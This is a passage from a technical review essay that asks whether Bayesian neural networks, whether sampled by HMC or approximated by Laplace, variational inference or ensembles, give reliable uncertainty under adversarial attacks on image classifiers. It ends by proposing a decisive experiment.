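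The attack would have to search for a high ratio, because an attack that ignores the spread might move into directions where the posterior is wide. Repeating the measurement on noisy, blurred and brightened images would show how many harmless inputs the threshold rejects. The experiment would separate the effect of the prior from that of averaging if it included a posterior with an ordinary Gaussian prior, one with EmpCov, and a MAP estimate trained until weight decay had removed the leftover weights.

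Existing studies each provide part of the evidence. Izmailov and colleagues measured the spread of the weights along each principal component but tested only corruptions and shifts. Feng and colleagues used adaptive attacks on HMC networks but reported overall detection scores, which don't show how the posterior varied along the attack directions.

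## Second point of dispute: is the posterior at fault, or its approximation?

Most of the Bayesian networks that attackers have broken used an approximation to the posterior that takes little compute. A defender of Bayesian methods can therefore argue that the attacks exploited the approximation and are little evidence against the posterior itself. Some results support this argument. On the spheres, MCMC succeeded where the bootstrap and the Laplace approximation failed. HMC gave high uncertainty in regions where dropout gave wrongly low uncertainty, and in the tests of Feng and colleagues it was the only method whose uncertainty still helped to detect the strongest attack on MNIST. But the argument can't explain every failure. Grosse and colleagues successfully attacked Gaussian process classifiers, whose posteriors are much closer to exact. D'Angelo and Henning used exact inference for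 infinitely wide ReLU networks and still found low uncertainty where it should have been high.

### What a single Gaussian leaves out

The posterior of a neural network can have many peaks, or modes. The Laplace approximation and ordinary variational inference approximate it with one Gaussian, which usually covers only one mode. How much this matters depends on whether the modes make different predictions. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) calculates the answer exactly in one setting.

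They studied regression networks with one hidden layer whose weights can take only one of $J$ preset values. Once those weights are fixed, the output layer is a Bayesian linear regression, which has a formula. The posterior predictive is then a mixture of $J$ Gaussians with means $m_j$, variances $v_j$ and weights $\pi_j$. Each $\pi_j$ reflects how well candidate $j$ explains the training data. The variance of the mixture is

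$$\sum_j \pi_j v_j+\sum_j \pi_j\,(m_j-\bar m)^2,\qquad \bar m=\sum_j\pi_j m_j$$

An approximation built around one candidate omits the variance that comes from disagreement between candidates. Suppose two candidates have equal weight and predict 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their mixture has a standard deviation of 1.02, about five times that of either candidate.

Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian prior and fitted them to random data. With ten input variables, up to 98% of the candidates contributed to the prediction in some settings. With more inputs, and about as many training points as hidden units, often only one did. Because a random draw can miss good candidates, they also constructed 1,000 that fit the training data equally well. These gave clearly different predictions, even in the settings where the random draw had found a single mode.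 The predictive variance also did not shrink when they increased the training set, the input dimension and the network in proportion.

This supports the defender's claim that one-mode approximations understate uncertainty, though the data were random and nobody attacked the networks. Extra modes help against an attack only if their predictions differ on the attacked input. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial digits usually fooled a second model trained on different data, so separately trained networks can share a weakness.

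Mean-field variational inference, the usual kind, treats the weights as independent and loses something else. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value in every training image. The data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. In a linear regression with 10,000 training points, data and noise variances of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 10, the inverse of the posterior covariance is

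$$\Lambda=10{,}000\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.01\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of $1/\Lambda_{ii}$, or a standard deviation of 0.01. If an attacker raises one pixel by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, the output changes by $0.5(w_1-w_2)$, which has a standard deviation of 7.1 under the true posterior and 0.007 under the mean-field one. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of $\Lambda$ makes the same error.

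A pixel that is always black causes no such problem, because its weight is uncorrelated with the others and keeps its full prior spread. So mean-field inference retains uncertainty about single pixels that never vary, but loses it for constant combinations of pixels that do vary. This loss can improve accuracy, and may partly explain why variational networks classified some corrupted digits better than HMC did.

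### What long HMC runs show

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample a real posterior as accurately as their resources allowed, running HMC for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 512 specialised chips. HMC simulates a particle moving over the posterior landscape, and the distance it travels between samples determines how different those samples are. They recommend a distance of $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, because in a Gaussian of that width the particle reaches a position independent of its start. For their prior, this took 70,248 gradient steps per sample, each over the whole training set. The three chains together needed more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

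The chains did not fully mix in weight space, but their predictions largely matched. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, a standard diagnostic showed similar variation within and across chains. In a two-dimensional slice through the landscape, samples from a single chain fell on three seemingly separate peaks. For some test images, the chain alternated between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it one near 0. Real posteriors therefore contain the disagreement that a Bayesian defence relies on.

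The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, averaged over clean images. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two.

| Method | Distance from HMC, clean | Same label as HMC, clean (%) | Same label as HMC, corrupted (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.074 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 70.9 |
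| Cyclical SGHMC | 0.099 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 76.4 |
| SGLD | 0.110 | 91.5 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.115 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.136 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Single SGD network | 0.190 | 85.5 | 72.0 | 71.0 |

SGLD and SGHMC are forms of MCMC that save time by estimating each gradient from a small batch of data. The cyclical version, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, came closest to HMC. A deep ensemble of 50 separately trained networks also came closer to HMC than mean-field inference did, although many researchers don't count deep ensembles as Bayesian. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise say that methods that reach several modes give the best uncertainty estimates.

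All the methods were further from HMC on corrupted images than on clean ones, so a good match on clean images is weak evidence of a good match under attack. Even the HMC chains gave different predictions for 14% of the corrupted images, compared with 6% of the clean ones.

The results on corrupted images are also evidence against the defender's view, because HMC was the least accurate method on them. Izmailov and colleagues significantly improved its accuracy on noisy images by sharpening the posterior, which moves it further from the one Bayes' rule gives. Better inference helped only a little in detecting unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, HMC had a detection score of 88.1 and the deep ensemble 85.3, while a specialised method based on distances between features scored 99.1.

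These runs also raise a doubt about the HMC network that Feng and colleagues attacked. Their chain took 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples, a distance of 0.02. By the rule above, that suits a prior with a standard deviation of 0.013. If their prior was as wide as the one for the ResNet-20 (0.45), successive samples would have a correlation of about 0.999 in directions the data don't constrain, and the 100 samples they kept would have less than a fifth of the true spread in those directions. The defender could then argue that even this HMC network was a poor approximation.

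### MCMC against a point estimate

Studies that compared MCMC with a single network under attack have reached conflicting conclusions. In *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020), Vadera, Shukla and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and compared an SGLD ensemble with a point estimate. They found that the ensemble was far more robust, and that its advantage grew as they added networks. According to Feng and colleagues, Arno Blaas found no difference in robustness between HMC and a deterministic network in his 2021 doctoral thesis. They call this the first negative evidence on the question.

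| Study | Posterior | Data | Attack | Posterior against point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vadera and colleagues | SGLD | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM and 40-step PGD, average of the losses | Far more robust |
| Blaas | HMC | MNIST, Fashion MNIST | Not described by Feng and colleagues | No difference |
| Feng and colleagues | HMC | MNIST, Fashion MNIST | FGSM and 40-step PGD, loss of the average | No advantage |

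Blaas may have used a strong attack in the thesis. In a January 2021 paper, Blaas and Roberts attacked variational networks with three versions of 20-step PGD and mentioned that they were running similar analyses with HMC. But the thesis may not have kept that design, so the comparison between Vadera and colleagues and Feng and colleagues is more informative.

Vadera and colleagues called their attack "incredibly strong" because it had access to every network in the ensemble. But it averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses, on the mistaken assumption that this gives the gradient of the ensemble's loss. Averaging them gives too much weight to networks the attack has already fooled and too little to the rest, as in the original tests of Carbone and colleagues' networks.

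A point estimate has only one loss, so the attack on it used the correct gradient. This alone could produce the gap that Vadera and colleagues reported. The gap could also widen with ensemble size, since a larger ensemble contains more fooled networks that can misdirect the attack.

Both groups used FGSM, which provides a check. When Feng and colleagues applied it to the loss of the averaged prediction on MNIST, the HMC network kept 21% accuracy and the deterministic one 37%. On Fashion MNIST the figures were 33% and 35%. Even a weak attack showed no Bayesian advantage once its gradient was correct. Attack strength probably explains most of the conflict, although the two groups also used different samplers, networks and ensemble sizes. Someone could test this by repeating the original experiment with the correct gradient. Vadera and colleagues averaged gradients partly to avoid holding thousands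 of networks in memory, but the correct gradient also avoids this, because it needs only two running sums, one of the networks' probabilities for the true class and one of the gradients of those probabilities.

The same flaw complicates their distillation result. They trained a student network to imitate the ensemble's averaged predictions on training images with a little random noise added. The student was only marginally more robust than the point estimate, and they suggest this is because it failed to copy the ensemble away from the training data. That is plausible, because random noise rarely resembles an adversarial perturbation. But the attack on the student used the correct gradient, so the ensemble may have been less robust than it looked.

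### How many samples are enough

A further weakness of every sampled posterior is that an attacker may find inputs where the sampled networks agree by chance. Suppose that at many inputs within the attacker's reach, 45% of the posterior assigns probability 1 to the wrong class and the rest assigns probability 1 to the right one. The exact average for the wrong class is then 0.45. With $N$ independent samples, the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.45\times0.55/N}$, or 0.16 for ten samples and 0.05 for 100. To reach a confidence of 0.9, the attacker needs an input where the sample average is 2.9 standard deviations above the exact one with ten samples, or 9 with 100. A search over many inputs could well find such an input with ten samples but is very unlikely to with 100.

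The attacker can exploit chance agreement only by knowing which samples the classifier will use. If the classifier draws new ones for each prediction, the attack has to work on networks that the attacker has not seen. For linear classifiers, Däubener and Fischer derived exactly when it fails. Let $M$ be the margin by which the new sample of networks prefers the true class to some other class, $g$ the gradient of this margin, and $\alpha$ the angle between the attack and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If $\cos\alpha$ is positive, a perturbation $\delta$ fails to produce that class as long as

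$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{M}{\|g\|_2\cos\alpha}$$

With a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aligned attack needs a perturbation of length 2, and one with $\cos\alpha=0.5$ needs length 4. An attacker who averages over more samples improves the alignment, but according to Däubener and Fischer, averaging over more samples at prediction time does not make the classifier more robust. The denominator of the formula may be why, since it is the slope of the margin along the attack, and a larger sample makes this slope less variable without changing its expected value. *Adv-BNN* (2018) reports a similar pattern for an adversarially trained network on ImageNet photographs, where 10 to 20 samples were enough for robust prediction at every perturbation size.

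*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) lets the number of samples depend on the input. After each draw, the method updates an upper and a lower bound on every class's average probability. With 95% probability, all the bounds hold at every step, so it is safe to stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. One rule stops when the leading class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound. Another stops when the bounds settle whether any class's average probability reaches a chosen confidence threshold.

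They tested the first rule on CIFAR-100 with a diagonal Laplace approximation and a limit of 200 samples per image. It used 48.6 samples on average and chose the same label as a 1,000-sample reference for 99.8% of images. Using the same number of samples for every image required 136 to match that agreement, though 30 already gave 98.4%. Half of the images needed at most 24 samples under the rule, while about a tenth were still unresolved at the limit.

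For ordinary images, then, sampling error is a small and manageable part of the problem. The guarantee does not bound the distance between the approximate posterior and the true one. It also assumes that the draws are independent and that the input does not depend on them. An attacker who knows the stored samples can choose the input based on them, and the bounds may then fail. Drawing new samples restores the guarantee, but this takes little compute only for approximations such as Laplace, variational inference and dropout. An HMC classifier normally reuses a stored set of correlated samples, so HMC is the most exposed to this kind of attack even though it is the most faithful method.

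### Posteriors for larger networks

HMC is infeasible for large pretrained models, so any Bayesian defence of them would have to use an approximation. An experiment by Denoodt and Hess suggests how narrow such a posterior can be. They fitted the Laplace approximation to all the weights of a publicly available ResNet-18 and chose the prior's inverse variance by the loss on held-out images. The best value, 300,000, limits each weight's standard deviation to 0.0018. If $d$ is the gradient of a logit with respect to the weights, the linear approximation limits that logit's standard deviation to $0.0018\,\|d\|$. A standard deviation of 4, enough to make a confident error noticeably less confident, would require a gradient of length about 2,200. Denoodt and Hess ran no attacks, so it is unknown whether attacked images produce gradients that large.

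None of the attack studies discussed here shows whether the posterior or its approximation is at fault in large pretrained models. Feng and colleagues successfully attacked Smith and Gal's pretrained ResNet-50, but its only Bayesian element was dropout just before the final layer. The largest networks they trained themselves were ResNet-18s, and they used HMC only on a much smaller network. They suggest testing BNNs whose priors come from public pretrained models, using attacks made without access to the posterior. There is reason to expect such BNNs to be vulnerable, since a Laplace or low-rank Gaussian approximation around one pretrained solution still covers only one mode. An ensemble fine-tuned from the same starting weights may also share features, and on the spheres an attack on shared features fooled every setting of the last layer.

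### Attacking a well-sampled posterior

A decisive experiment would use a network small enough for long HMC runs and fit every method to the same data with the same prior. It would compare a MAP estimate, diagonal and full Laplace approximations, mean-field inference, a deep ensemble, cyclical SGHMC and HMC. The HMC chains would travel the recommended distance between samples, and the researchers would check that separate chains agree on both clean and attacked images.

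The attack would first follow the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, then lower the uncertainty. It would increase the number of samples per step until its success rate stopped rising. A gradient-free search would guard against misleading gradients. The crucial step is to build the attack on one set of HMC chains and score it on another set the attacker has not seen. If the second set is also confidently wrong, the posterior itself is at fault, at least for that model and prior. If the second set is uncertain, the attack exploited the particular samples in the first set, and the defender's reply holds for the errors the attack found.

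The methods that need less computation than HMC would show how much of the protection remains when the posterior is approximated. If the share of undetected errors, at a 1% false-alarm rate, fell steadily as the methods came closer to HMC, better inference would be worth the extra computation. If it stayed level from the deep ensemble onwards, researchers would do better to change the prior or the architecture.
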